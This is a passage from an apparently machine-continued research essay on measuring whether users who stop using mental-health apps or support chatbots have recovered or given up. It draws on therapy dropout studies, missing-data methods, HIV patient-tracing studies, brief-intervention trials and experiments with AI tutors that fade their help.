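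Of these 53, 15 had recovered and 5 had improved by a clinically significant amount, so 20 (38%) were better when they left. Another 28 showed no clinically significant change and 5 had got worse. In a smaller group of 27 dropouts with depression scores, 15 had improved, although only 10 had a final score below the cut-off for depression.

The 38% figure is probably too high for dropouts as a whole because it leaves out the women who quit soonest. If none of the 23 who left after one session had improved, the share would be 20 out of 76, or 26%. However, the trials measured symptoms only at even-numbered sessions, so some last scores were a week old and may have missed late progress. Szafranski and colleagues had no scores from after the women left, so they can't say how many stayed well.

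The women who had improved attended an average of 6.0 sessions before leaving, and the others attended 3.9. So women who left this treatment very early were less likely to have improved. But the averages are too close to tell which individuals had improved, and women who stayed longer also had more time to get better for other reasons.

Whether such people count as dropouts can depend entirely on a trial's design. Szafranski and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Galovski and colleagues let the length of PTSD treatment vary. Of those who completed treatment, 58% finished before the twelfth session because their PTSD and depression scores had fallen below set cut-offs. Galovski and colleagues counted them as early responders. In a trial with a fixed number of sessions, someone who left at the same point with the same scores would have counted as a dropout.

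### Leaving because one treatment isn't enough

Clinics can also record why a patient left, and their records include a group that satisfied and dissatisfied leavers both leave out. Rasing, Stikkelbroek and colleagues (2021), in *Pragmatic Quasi-Experimental Controlled Trial Evaluating the Outcomes of Blended CBT*, compared three kinds of treatment for 129 Dutch adolescents and young adults with depression. Of these patients, 58 (45%) dropped out:

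| Reason | Blended CBT | Face-to-face CBT | Usual treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression had eased | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Lacked motivation or confidence in the treatment | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Needed more intensive care | 8 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Never started | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Not explained | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest group, 24 of the 58, left the trial's treatment because they needed more help than it offered. Some received extra medication or trauma therapy, and some went into hospital after a suicide attempt. They hadn't graduated, but most hadn't given up on treatment. Their clinicians had arranged stronger treatment for them.

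These 24 people don't fit a scheme that sorts every leaver into "graduated" or "abandoned". Counting them as abandonments puts graduates at 14 of 51, or 27%, and makes a clinic look worse for having referred people on. Leaving them out raises the share to 14 of 27, or 52%, but then readers can't tell how often the treatment fell short. The worst mistake would be to call them graduates. A service could do this if it saw only that they had stopped coming and that their scores improved some months later, after the more intensive care had worked.

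Any record of departures should have a separate category for people who moved to more intensive care, however few they are, because a reminder to log back in would be useless to a patient in hospital and a congratulatory message would be cruel.

The numbers in each column are too small to show that people leave different kinds of treatment for different reasons. Rasing and colleagues also don't report scores for each group of leavers, so it isn't clear how much the depression of the 14 had eased or whether it came back. Still, someone in the clinic gave a reason for 57 of the 58 departures, far more than researchers got from any of the app surveys without phoning people.

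### What an app can borrow

Repeated symptom scores are the easiest thing for an app to copy. An app that asked for a PHQ-9 or GAD-7 every week or two would usually have a recent score for anyone who had used it for a while, and could calculate whether their score had changed reliably before they stopped using it. It would still miss the earliest leavers, as the PTSD trials did.

An app's developers can also decide in advance what counts as an early success. *Trauma-focused dialectical behavior therapy* (2025), the plan for a trial with people who have borderline personality disorder, has separate categories for people who never start, leave in the first four sessions, leave later, are withdrawn by their therapists, or stop taking part in the research, and another for "early remission". To qualify for early remission, patients must have had at least 12 sessions, have no more than mild symptoms,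 and no longer meet the criteria for the disorder, as judged by diagnosticians who don't know which treatment they had. Few developers could pay for diagnostic interviews, but any of them could write down a minimum length of use and a target score before launch, so that nobody can later relabel a disappointing retention curve as a success.

The good-enough level model applies less well to self-guided apps. Its best support comes from therapy with planned endings, whereas app users just stop opening the app. People who leave an app are therefore more like the mixed groups in the American studies, where early dropouts made short treatment look worse. They probably include an even larger share of people who gave up, since leaving an app doesn't require a phone call or an awkward conversation.

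People in therapy also have reasons to stop once they feel well enough, because each session takes an afternoon and often costs money. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing. Nobody has tested this, but some people may keep talking to a chatbot long after they have improved enough to leave a therapist, so when they stop could be a weaker sign of how well they are.

The clinician is the hardest part of this care for an app to replace. In the Dutch trial, a clinician noticed when an adolescent was getting worse and found more intensive care for them. A conversational agent might detect some of the same signs while users are still talking to it, but not after they stop. Most apps also have no ward or specialist to send users to.

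## Tracing people who went silent

When someone stops opening an app and answering its questionnaires, researchers can use existing data to estimate how the person is doing, or they can find the person and ask. Estimating is far cheaper, and guidelines for clinical trials call for it. But every estimate depends on an assumption about why people went silent, and researchers can't test that assumption with the existing data.

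### What a filled-in score assumes

The simplest assumption is that people's silence is accidental, as if a server had lost every tenth questionnaire. Statisticians call scores lost this way *missing completely at random*. If so, the people who didn't answer would resemble the people who did.

A weaker assumption has the confusing name *missing at random*. It allows silence to depend on things the researchers recorded, such as a person's first score or the number of modules they finished. But among people with the same records, those who now feel well must be as likely to answer as those who feel terrible. If *Y* is the score and *X* is everything recorded about the person:

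P(answers | *X*, *Y*) = P(answers | *X*)

When this doesn't hold, the scores are *missing not at random*, because whether a person responds depends on the score they would have given. Marta might ignore the questionnaire because she is better, or Joel because he hasn't improved.

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can test for this with the data in hand, since the test would need the missing scores. Among the weight-loss surgery patients it discusses, those who do badly might see doctors more often and so have fuller records, or they might go elsewhere for care and have emptier ones. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) also raises the possibility that patients who do badly have fuller records. App data would show the same pattern if many of the silent users had graduated.

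Suppose Marta and Joel both had a GAD-7 score of 13 at sign-up and 11 after two weeks, then stopped answering. By week eight, Marta's true score is 4 and Joel's is 12. Here is what four common repairs would give them, with invented averages for the people who did answer:

| Repair | What it assumes | Score for Marta and for Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the first score forward | People who went silent never improved | 13 |
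| Carry the last score forward | Nothing changed after the last questionnaire | 11 |
| Use the average of everyone who answered | Leavers resemble stayers | 6 |
| Use the average of people with similar first scores and similar use | Leavers resemble stayers with the same records | 8 |

Each repair gives Marta and Joel the same score because their records are identical. The last one happens to get their average exactly right but is off by four points for each of them. Even with a very good repair, a service may therefore learn how its silent users are doing on average without learning which of them, or how many, are well.

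Carrying the last score forward, which researchers often treat as the cautious choice, is cautious for people like Marta but would hide the decline of someone who got worse after leaving.

### Did the missing people do worse?

Researchers can check these repairs if some of the missing people turn up later. Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018), in *Wish You Were Here*, pooled three Australian trials of five-lesson iCBT courses for anxiety and depression. Of the 820 participants, 138 didn't fill in the PHQ-9 at the end of the eight weeks, but 55 of those 138 answered three months later. The researchers compared these 55 real scores with what each repair would have predicted:

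| Source of the score | Average PHQ-9 |
|---|---|
| The 55 people's own answers | 8.1 |
| First score carried forward | 13.8 |
| Last score carried forward | 10.0 |
| Average based on everyone who answered | 5.9 |
| Estimate adjusted for first score and lessons completed | 7.5 |

The missing people were doing worse than the people who answered on time, so ignoring them would have made the courses look better than they were. If most of the 55 had gone silent because they were well, we'd expect their average at or below 5.9.

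But they had also improved a good deal. Their average fell by 5.6 points, from 13.7 to 8.1, compared with a fall of 6.4 points for the whole sample. Their worse final average largely reflects a worse starting point. These averages don't show how many people could manage alone. With an average of 8.1, all 55 people could have scored about 8, or 27 could have scored 4 and 28 scored 12.

Karin and colleagues argue that the adjusted estimate came close enough to rule out scores missing not at random, but that seems too strong. The true average for people like the 55 could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 to 10.1, and the other 83 never answered at all. The 83 had similar first scores to the 55, but Marta and Joel also had similar first scores to each other, so this doesn't show that the two groups' later scores were similar. "Missing" here also means that someone dropped out of the study, and 20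 of the 138 had opened all five lessons.

A later study, *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021), repeated the analysis on a much larger group in ordinary care. It used records from 6,701 patients of Australia's MindSpot Clinic, 36% of whom gave no score at the end of treatment. After adjusting for first scores and lessons completed, the researchers estimated that the missing patients averaged 8.8 on the PHQ-9, compared with 6.3 for those who answered.

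Nobody contacted the missing patients to check the estimate of 8.8, which is weakest for those who left earliest. About 95% of the 513 patients who completed only one lesson gave no final score, so the estimate for those 487 or so patients is based on roughly 26 people. It would make the undisclosed outcomes look worse than they were if patients who quit after one lesson were more likely to answer when they still wanted help, and better if grateful patients were more likely to answer.

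Together, the two studies are evidence against the idea that most people who go silent have succeeded, at least in courses like these, though a large minority may well have.

### Asking a random few

The other option is to collect some of the missing answers. In *double sampling*, researchers draw a random sample of the people who didn't respond and try much harder to reach them than they could for everyone. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces the design to Neyman in 1938 and to Hansen and Hurwitz, who applied it to surveys in 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz's version began with a cheap postal survey, and interviewers then visited a random sample of the people who hadn't replied.

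Researchers draw the second sample at random from the people who went silent, so it resembles the rest of them apart from chance differences, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they draw one person in ten, each person drawn counts for ten in the final estimate. In the Australian trials, the research team tried to reach everybody, and the 55 people who reappeared were those who chose to answer, so they weren't a random sample.

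### What HIV clinics found

The best worked example comes from HIV clinics in East Africa. People with HIV need to keep taking their medicine, so clinics worry when a patient stops coming. In *Retention in Care and Patient-Reported Reasons for Undocumented Transfer or Stopping Care*, Geng, Odeny and colleagues (2016) followed 18,081 adults who started treatment at 14 clinics in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. The clinics lost track of 3,250 of them, meaning these patients were more than 90 days late for an appointment and hadn't come back.

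The researchers drew 579 of the lost patients at random, and health workers went looking for them in their communities. They typically needed two trips to settle each case. They found out whether the patient was alive in 497 cases (86%), and for 278 of the 340 who were alive, they also learned whether the patient was still getting treatment. The researchers then weighted these results to represent everyone the clinics had lost:

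| Two years after starting treatment | Clinic records alone | With tracing |
|---|---|---|
| In care at the original clinic | 67% | 69% |
| In care at another clinic | 4% | 14% |
| Dead | 3% | 12% |
| Alive and out of care | Not known | 6% |
| Lost | 26% | None |

Most of the patients recorded as "lost" had not stopped treatment. Many had moved to another clinic without telling the first one, usually because the new one was easier to reach. But tracing found four times as many deaths as the clinics knew about, so it would also have been wrong to assume that the lost patients were fine.

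HIV researchers had much the same argument as Eysenbach and Christensen and Mackinnon. According to aidsmap's *Majority of patients lost to follow-up still alive one year later*, an earlier team in Mbarara, Uganda, objected to the common assumption that every patient lost to follow-up has had a bad outcome. It settled the question for its own clinic by tracing 128 of 829 such patients.

The answer differs a great deal from place to place, though. *Outcomes and associated risk factors of patients traced* covers a clinic in Lilongwe, Malawi. *Cost of using a patient tracer to reduce loss to follow-up* covers a programme in Johannesburg, and *Self-transfers and factors associated with successful tracing among persons lost to follow-up* covers public clinics in Sheema, a district of Uganda. These studies tried to trace everyone they could instead of a random sample, but the contrast is still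 striking:

| Place | Lost patients with results | Still in care somewhere | Stopped treatment | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilongwe | 534 | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| Johannesburg | 260 | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Sheema | 704 | 82% | 5% | 13% |

Using the figures from Lilongwe at a clinic in Sheema would have overestimated deaths among its lost patients threefold. Apps probably differ at least as much as clinics do, so the share of graduates found by tracing one app's users wouldn't be much help in estimating the share for another.

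In Johannesburg, 29 of the 260 patients had never missed an appointment, and the clinic's records were wrong about them. App usage data could contain the same error when someone changes phones and opens a new account.

An app service could follow these studies' method, but their numbers wouldn't carry over, because people don't graduate from HIV treatment. In Geng and colleagues' study, 22% of the 78 traced patients who had stopped care said they felt well and saw no reason to come. That is a dangerous mistake for someone with HIV, but an app user who has learned to handle panic may be right to see no reason to continue. An app service would therefore have to ask how people cope as well as how they feel.

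Some patients quietly changed clinics, and users of conversational agents can do something similar. Someone can stop talking to one chatbot and take the same worries to another every night. They might honestly tell a caller that they feel fine and no longer need the first one, and the caller would record a graduation unless the questions also covered other apps and chatbots.

### A worked example for an app

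None of the app studies above tried to contact a random sample of silent users. The Leipzig team probably came closest when it phoned all 17 of its dropouts. In their later study, Karin and colleagues mention a follow-up survey of dropouts only as an idea for future research.

Suppose an app for panic attacks has 1,000 silent users. The service picks 100 of them at random and reaches 80 by phone. Of these 80, 24 are well and managing alone, meaning they have few symptoms and handle panic without any app or therapist.

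The estimate is 24 out of 80, or 30%, which would be about 300 of the 1,000 silent users. A different random draw would have given a slightly different answer. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 80) ≈ 0.10

So the estimate is 30%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points.

That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, and it assumes that the 20 people nobody reached are like the 80 who answered. If none of the 20 are managing alone, the share is 24 out of 100, or 24%. If all of them are, it is 44 out of 100, or 44%. Coppock and colleagues recommend reporting this worst-case range whenever the second round of contact is incomplete. The ends of the range have their own margins, so a cautious estimate is that between about 16% and 54% of silent users are managing alone.

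That range is wide, but it would still rule out the claim that nearly all silent users have given up, and it would fairly clearly rule out the claim that a large majority have graduated.

The range depends mainly on how many of the chosen people the service reaches:

| What the service does | Well and managing alone | Estimate | Margin from chance | Range allowing for people not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
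| Draws 100, reaches 80 | 24 | 30% | ±10 points | 24–44% |
| Draws 400, reaches 320 | 96 | 30% | ±5 points | 24–44% |
| Draws 100, reaches 95 | 29 | 31% | ±9 points | 29–34% |
| Draws 100, reaches 22 | 7 | 32% | ±19 points | 7–85% |
| Emails all 1,000, gets 200 replies | 60 | 30% | ±6 points | 6–86% |

Calling four times as many people halves the margin of error from chance but, as with the exit surveys, leaves the range unchanged. Reaching 15 more of the original 100 people narrows the range from 20 points to 5. A service with a fixed budget would usually do better to sample fewer people and try harder to reach each one. The ordinary exit survey in the bottom row gets 200 replies but has the widest range.

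Reaching 80 in 100 may be optimistic. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* describes a clinic in Kampala that lost contact with 806 patients. It had no contact details for 400 and couldn't locate another 230, so it found only 176 (22%), the rate used in the fourth row. Many people install an app without giving a phone number, and many ignore calls from unknown numbers.

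The people a service can't reach may also be the ones doing worst. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, a study of 410 HIV patients, 22 were still missing after tracing. Before treatment, those 22 had much lower counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys than the patients who remained in care. If silent app users follow this pattern, the true share in the worked example is closer to 24% than to 44%. But the users who can't be reached could also be doing better, since someone who has recovered from panic may not want to discuss it with a stranger.

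A service that belongs to a health system could avoid the problem of unanswered calls by looking some people up in medical records. Levis and colleagues suggest this for surgery patients. It would work less well here, because Marta and Joel might both have no further treatment on record.

### When the call itself changes things

Contacting people to find out how they are doing can also affect their outcomes. Bershetyn, Odeny and colleagues (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Tracing by Peer Health Workers*, measured this effect among 5,781 patients lost to follow-up at East African HIV clinics. Researchers had picked 991 of them at random for tracing, so the rest could serve as a comparison group. When health workers found a patient, they spent 10 to 15 minutes asking a few questions and encouraging the patient to return.

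Within a year, 13.3% of the patients picked for tracing had come back to the clinic, compared with 10.0% of the others. The difference is small, but most of those picked couldn't have responded to a visit, because they had died, were already in care elsewhere, or never met a health worker in person. Only 148 of the 991 picked (15%) were out of care and spoke to a health worker. If the whole difference of 3.3 percentage points came from those 148, the visit raised their chance of returning by 3.3 / 0.15, or about 22 points. Bershetyn and colleagues reached the same figure with a more formal method, with a range of 15% to 37%. The effect had a half-life of about a week.

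This is good news for a clinic, but it makes graduation harder for a service to measure, because a call might send someone back to an app they had outgrown or remind them to practise an exercise they had forgotten. The caller should therefore ask about the time before the call, such as what happened in the last panic attack, and record the answers before offering any help. The service can also copy the comparison above. If the people it drew for calls reopen the app more often than the silent users it left alone, the calls are bringing people back, and the service should leave those returns out of its retention figures.

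Double sampling works only if people give the same answers in the second round that they would have given in the first, an assumption Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. They warn that it can fail if the second round uses a different method, offers money or comes much later. An app that normally collects scores on a screen but phones its silent users changes the method, and people may be more polite to a caller than on a form. Texting the same short questionnaire first, and phoning only those who don't reply, would limit the problem.

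### Permission to get in touch

People who leave an app haven't necessarily agreed to hear from it again. In the HIV studies, the Lilongwe clinic traced only patients who had consented to tracing. In East Africa, ethics boards didn't require consent because the clinics already traced patients as part of ordinary care.

An app service would have trouble making the second argument. An interruption in HIV treatment can kill, and patients know that their clinic may come looking for them. Someone who stops using a breathing exercise usually faces no such danger and may consider the decision private. Contact can also do harm, because a partner, parent or employer might see the message and learn that the person had sought help. HIV health workers often got their information from relatives or neighbours, but a mental-health service shouldn't do that for research.

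It is probably fairest to ask people at sign-up, separately from any marketing permissions, whether the service may contact them to ask how they are if they stop using the app. People could choose how they want to be contacted and change their minds at any time. The service should limit the number of contact attempts, even though a lower limit means reaching fewer people. Callers would need to accept a refusal immediately and know where to send anyone in danger. Random sampling also helps, since 900 of the 1,000 silent users would never get a call.

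Asking permission makes the result less certain. Suppose only 600 of the 1,000 silent users had agreed to contact, and the service got the same results from a sample of 100 of them. The range of 24% to 44% would then apply only to those 600. For all 1,000, the range would be about 14% to 66%, because the outcomes of the other 400 would be unknown. Burying the permission in the terms of use would probably not help, because people who feel tricked into a call are unlikely to give frank answers about their mental health.

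## Experiments that shorten, fade or withdraw support

Tracing people after they stop using an app can show how they are doing, but not whether more help would have left them better off. To find that out, researchers have to vary the amount of help themselves, because people who choose to stop early differ from people who carry on. Some trials shorten a treatment. Others, mostly in tutoring, reduce help as a learner improves, or remove it and test what the learner can do alone.

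### One lesson compared with five

In *An online therapist-guided ultra-brief treatment for depression and anxiety*, Bisby, Balakumar and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 242 Australian adults to a single online lesson, an eight-week, five-lesson iCBT course, or a waiting list. The single lesson was nearly identical to the first lesson of the long course, but had three extra slides introducing skills that the course teaches later: challenging unhelpful thoughts, managing physical symptoms and gradually facing feared situations. People could speak to a psychologist after the lesson, though about a third didn't.

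Nine weeks after the start, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen from 11.8 to 8.1 in the one-lesson group and from 10.7 to 7.7 in the five-lesson group. In the waiting-list group it had barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.3. Anxiety scores showed much the same pattern.

A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so similar averages don't prove that the shorter treatment is as good. Researchers use a *non-inferiority* test instead. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is how much worse the shorter treatment could be and still be acceptable. Afterward, they calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well. If even the worst end of that range falls inside the margin, the shorter treatment is non-inferior.

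Bisby and colleagues planned a margin of about 3 points on the PHQ-9 and 2.6 on the GAD-7, and later added a stricter one. They compared only the average difference with these margins, which is easier to pass than the usual test. This table adds the worst end of each range:

| One lesson compared with five | Average difference | Worst plausible difference | Planned margin | Stricter margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
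| Depression, week 9 | 0.48 worse | 2.14 worse | 3.03 | 1.25 |
| Depression, 3-month follow-up | 1.52 worse | 3.55 worse | 3.03 | 1.25 |
| Anxiety, week 9 | 0.32 worse | 1.84 worse | 2.58 | 1.16 |
| Anxiety, 3-month follow-up | 0.14 worse | 1.92 worse | 2.58 | 1.16 |

By the usual test, one lesson meets the planned margin in every comparison except depression at the later follow-up, but it never meets the stricter margin. The one-lesson group started about a point higher on both scales, which counts against it in these comparisons. The trial therefore fairly clearly rules out a large short-term loss from skipping four lessons, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, and the benefit for depression may fade sooner after one lesson.

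*Increasing the accessibility to internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* reports a trial that halved the reading in an iCBT course, from about 60,000 words to 30,000. The condensed version was non-inferior to the full one straight after treatment. A year later, the result was inconclusive because the confidence interval extended past the margin in both directions.

A non-inferior treatment can also leave most people still needing help. In Bisby and colleagues' trial, only 14 people given one lesson and 15 given five had a reliable improvement in depression, less than a fifth of each group. Of those given one lesson, 31% thought it was enough for their difficulties, compared with 54% of those given five. A quarter of the one-lesson group had looked for more treatment by week nine.

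### Ten minutes, or a game of Tetris

The strongest single-session results concern a much narrower problem, intrusive memories. Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, recruited 144 Swedish healthcare workers who kept seeing unwanted images of traumatic events from work during the pandemic. With a researcher on the phone, half of them briefly brought one such image to mind and then played Tetris for 20 minutes, picturing how each block would look when turned. The game is meant to compete with the image for the same mental resources. The other half listened to a philosophy podcast.

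Five weeks later, the median number of intrusive memories was one in the Tetris group and five in the podcast group. The Tetris group also had fewer post-traumatic symptoms after six months. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* describes a similar trial with intensive-care staff, in which the median was one for staff who had the session immediately and ten for those still waiting for it.

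Participants in the Swedish trial could repeat the procedure on their own for other memories, using a public Tetris website. The trial platform's log might therefore show one day of use for someone who was still using the technique months later.

Single sessions for depression in general have done much less. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) tested twelve self-guided programmes of about ten minutes each on 7,505 American adults. Nearly all the programmes immediately made people feel more hopeful or more able to act. But four weeks later, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.99 points in the control group, which had spent the ten minutes on material unrelated to mental health. The programmes lowered scores by a further 0.35 points on average, so about 90% of their users' improvement would probably have happened anyway. The two best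 programmes each lowered scores by about 0.75 points more than the control, but neither result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In *Longer Single-Session Interventions May Not Be Better*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 1,145 online workers with depression a programme lasting 15, 9, 5 or 3 minutes, and found no significant difference between the versions eight weeks later. Depression scores fell by about 3 points overall, roughly as much as in the megastudy's control group. The trial had no untreated group, so the 3-minute version may have worked as well as the 15-minute one, or none of the versions may have done much. In their other trial, with 262 lonely adults, an 8-minute programme beat a 23-minute version by 2.6 points on a scale from 20 to 80.

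A shorter course isn't always enough in face-to-face therapy either. *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* includes one trial in which six sessions of CBT left people more anxious than twelve did, and another in which seven sessions did about as well as fourteen in the short term.

### Is a one-day user a dropout?

Someone who left Bisby and colleagues' long course after its first lesson would have completed 20% of it and count as a dropout under most adherence rules, while someone in the other group who read almost the same slides had completed 100%. The number of lessons therefore reflects how the designers structured the course more than what either person learned.

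Smith and colleagues suggest that, for some problems, researchers should try to reduce how long people need a programme rather than increase its use, and they cite this trial and the work on intrusive memories in support. The trials also undermine the assumption that nobody can graduate on the first day, which was used earlier to put limits on the number of graduates.

But these trials don't justify calling one-day users graduates. In the megastudy's control group, whose ten-minute programme had nothing to do with mental health, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of about 3 points in a month, so a one-day user whose score falls that much may not have been helped by the app. The trial sessions were also complete in themselves, whereas a first day with an ordinary app may consist of making an account and reading a welcome screen. A first conversation with an open-ended agent could be about anything.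 Until a service has asked these people how they are doing, the accurate label for them is "used once, outcome unknown".

The one-lesson result comes from a course with a psychologist available, so it applies only partly to apps that people use alone. *Things you do* (2024) reports reductions in depression and anxiety from a fully automated ultra-brief programme. The Australian and New Zealand register of clinical trials (ANZCTR) lists a more recent trial of a self-guided single-session course from Bisby's university.

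### A tutor that adjusts its help

A short course gives everybody less help from the start. Fading is harder to test because the amount of help has to depend on what each person can do. Tutoring suits experiments on fading because a tutor can check whether an answer is right.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, compared three AI tutors built on the same language model. The 131 adults in the study each did three short programming tasks in one sitting, with a different tutor for each. Tutor A answered questions and wrote code whenever a learner asked. Tutor B only asked questions, and if a learner was stuck, it reworded the question without making it easier.

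Tutor C treated each task as a handful of decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner got stuck on one, it worked through these steps:

1. Name the decision and point to where the answer can be found.
2. Ask again, with a specific hint.
3. Work through a smaller problem of the same kind, and ask the learner to apply it.
4. Settle that one decision for the learner and move on.

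If *r* is the current step, the rule for the next one is:

- *r* returns to 1 if the learner made use of the help
- *r* goes up by 1 if the tutor gave help and the learner didn't use it
- *r* stays the same otherwise, for example after a simple factual question

Tutor C faded its support by returning to step 1. To decide whether the learner had used the help, it checked their messages and work for set patterns. If those were inconclusive, it used the language model to classify the case, and if that was unclear too, it counted a fairly long reply as use.

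| | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away the whole answer | 59.5% of sessions | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Learner showed distress | 0.8% of sessions | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| Average frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Tutors B and C gave away the whole answer only when a learner said they were giving up, or when one stage had lasted a set number of rounds. 21 of the 131 learners with Tutor B and 8 with Tutor C were given the answer this way. The number was probably higher with Tutor B because a stuck learner could do nothing to get easier questions, so saying they were giving up was the only way to get real help. With Tutor C, a failed attempt brought a more useful hint. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that some learners may have said they were giving up just to get the answer.

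The result supports adjusting help to the learner, but it is weak evidence about fading by itself. Tutor C also increased its help, settled single decisions and wrote code, none of which Tutor B normally did, and the increases in help may explain most of the difference. The analysis covers only the 131 of 162 starters who finished all three tasks, so its comparison of how often people gave up leaves out those who quit the study. Nobody tested the learners later without a tutor, so Tutor C's learners may not have learned more.

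Hou and colleagues also checked what learners had done just before Tutor C reduced its help. Of the 515 cases they coded, only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In many of the others, the learner had fixed the plan or program. When the learner's message concerned the right decision, the tutor later had to settle 28.8% of the decisions still open, compared with 40.3% when it didn't. The message's length mattered less. Stepping back was reasonably safe even after a brief "it's fine", though that finding rests on just 49 open decisions.

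A support agent shouldn't copy that last part. The learners couldn't finish until their programs passed a set of tests, but Joel can tell an agent he is fine, and there is no test of that until his next panic attack.

### Falling use alongside rising skill

A study of Copa, an AI helper for school science, comes closer to the problem of reading a usage log. In *Evidence-Decision-Feedback*, Cohn, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 33 pairs of American students aged 15 and 16, who programmed simulations of moving trucks and drones and could ask Copa for help. The software scored each pair's program as they built it, which gave the researchers a measure of skill independent of how often the pair asked for help.

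Requests fell as scores rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent link. A pair's rank on skill accounts for only about 7% of the variation in its rank on requests. If both measures followed bell curves, students with above-average scores would make fewer requests than average nearly six times in ten, compared with five by chance. The correlation suggests a general tendency, but it is far too weak for a drop in requests to show that a particular pair had learned the material.

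The study by Cohn and colleagues also can't show why requests fell. It had no comparison group, and they describe their results as correlational. Scores rose as a session went on, so students may have asked less towards the end because they were tired or because Copa annoyed them. They rated the usefulness of its suggestions at 2.77 out of 5, and some were frustrated that it wouldn't give direct answers. About 59% of the help came while scores were below 40%, but if students also spent 59% of their time below 40%, that figure would show no decline.

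The design is still worth copying because a separate measure of skill can distinguish a fall in requests while skill rises from a fall while skill stays flat, which a usage log alone can't do. One weakness of Copa's scores as a model is that students earned them while Copa was there to help.

### Taking the help away

A withdrawal test fixes that weakness by removing the help and measuring what people can do alone. The best-known example with AI is a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Kadir (2026) reports in *LearnAdapt Praxis* that the team measured practice with help separately from later performance without it, and found that the effect of AI depended on how the tutoring was set up. Hou and colleagues describe the pattern that worries researchers, in which students with an assistant did better during practice and worse once they lost it.

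Later studies of programming had similar results. Cohn and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4's feedback on error messages helped students on tasks where they had it, but not afterwards. Hou and colleagues cite another in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both raised task scores, but neither increased how much students learned.

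These results matter for support agents because good performance with help can hide a lack of skill. Joel might get through every panic attack while an agent talks him through his breathing, and his GAD-7 score might fall, yet he could be helpless if an attack came on a bus with no signal. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI tutor needs to tell temporary task completion from long-term mastery before it withdraws support. The paper presents no data of its own, but the distinction also applies to Joel.

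Emotional support is harder to test this way, because researchers can't choose when someone has a panic attack as a teacher can choose when to set an exam, and it would be wrong to withdraw help from someone in crisis for an experiment. The follow-up in Bisby and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of what a test might find, because both treatments had ended by then. Between week nine and that follow-up, average depression scores rose by 1.2 points in the one-lesson group and by 0.2 in the five-lesson group. However, these scores measure symptoms and don't show how people coped when something went wrong.

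### A trial for a support agent

A randomised trial could test whether the fading that Kelly and colleagues recommend for support agents improves outcomes.

Suppose a service recruits adults who have used its agent for four weeks to help with panic attacks. It randomly assigns half of them to planned fading and leaves the agent unchanged for the other half. In the fading group, the agent starts by guiding each exercise, then asks what the user would try first, and finally only checks in, weekly and then monthly. It moves to the next stage when the user has handled an attack alone.

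Six months later, researchers blind to group assignment contact everybody, including people who stopped using the agent long before. They collect a GAD-7 score and ask what happened in the last panic attack, using a measure of coping that doesn't involve the agent. The number of conversations can't be an outcome, because the trial reduces that number in one group.

Fading would succeed if symptoms were no worse than with steady availability and more people could cope alone. The first part is a non-inferiority question, and a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

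*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × *s*² / margin²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, which was about 5 on the GAD-7 in Bisby and colleagues' trial. The 1.96 sets a one-in-forty chance of accepting a treatment that is worse by the full margin, and the 1.28 sets a 90% chance of accepting one that is equal. With a margin of 1.5 points, *n* is about 234. If a fifth of people don't answer at six months, the trial needs about 293 in each group. A margin of 1 point would more than double the number needed.

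The design resembles Eysenbach's withdrawal trial, but here the researchers would hope to find lasting learning, which would have spoiled his comparison.

The most serious risk is that someone gets worse just as the agent reduces its support, and that nobody notices for weeks because check-ins are monthly. People who have confided in an agent may also feel rejected when it says less, so the service should explain the plan before they join the experiment and let them leave the experiment at any time.

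Others will look for help elsewhere. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when given the option. Kadir built software that blocks coaching during an independent task. It passed all 3,990 checks in scripted runs without human learners, but Kadir notes that it can't stop anyone from using another tool. If many people in the fading group moved to a different chatbot, the trial would partly be comparing two chatbots, so the researchers need to ask about other chatbots at follow-up.

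### When to bring support back

Tutor C makes a learner go through three rounds of hints before it settles a decision. That is reasonable for a bus-fare calculator, but not for someone in the middle of a panic attack. A support agent should be slow to reduce help and quick to restore it:

| What happens | What the service does |
|---|---|
| The user asks for more help | Gives it immediately, with no requirement to try alone first |
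| The user couldn't handle an attack | Returns to guided exercises for at least two weeks |
| The GAD-7 score rises 4 points above its level when fading began | Does the same, and suggests seeing a clinician |
| The user may be in danger | Stops fading and connects them with human crisis support |
| The user misses two check-ins | Sends one message asking how they are, and doesn't assume they are well |
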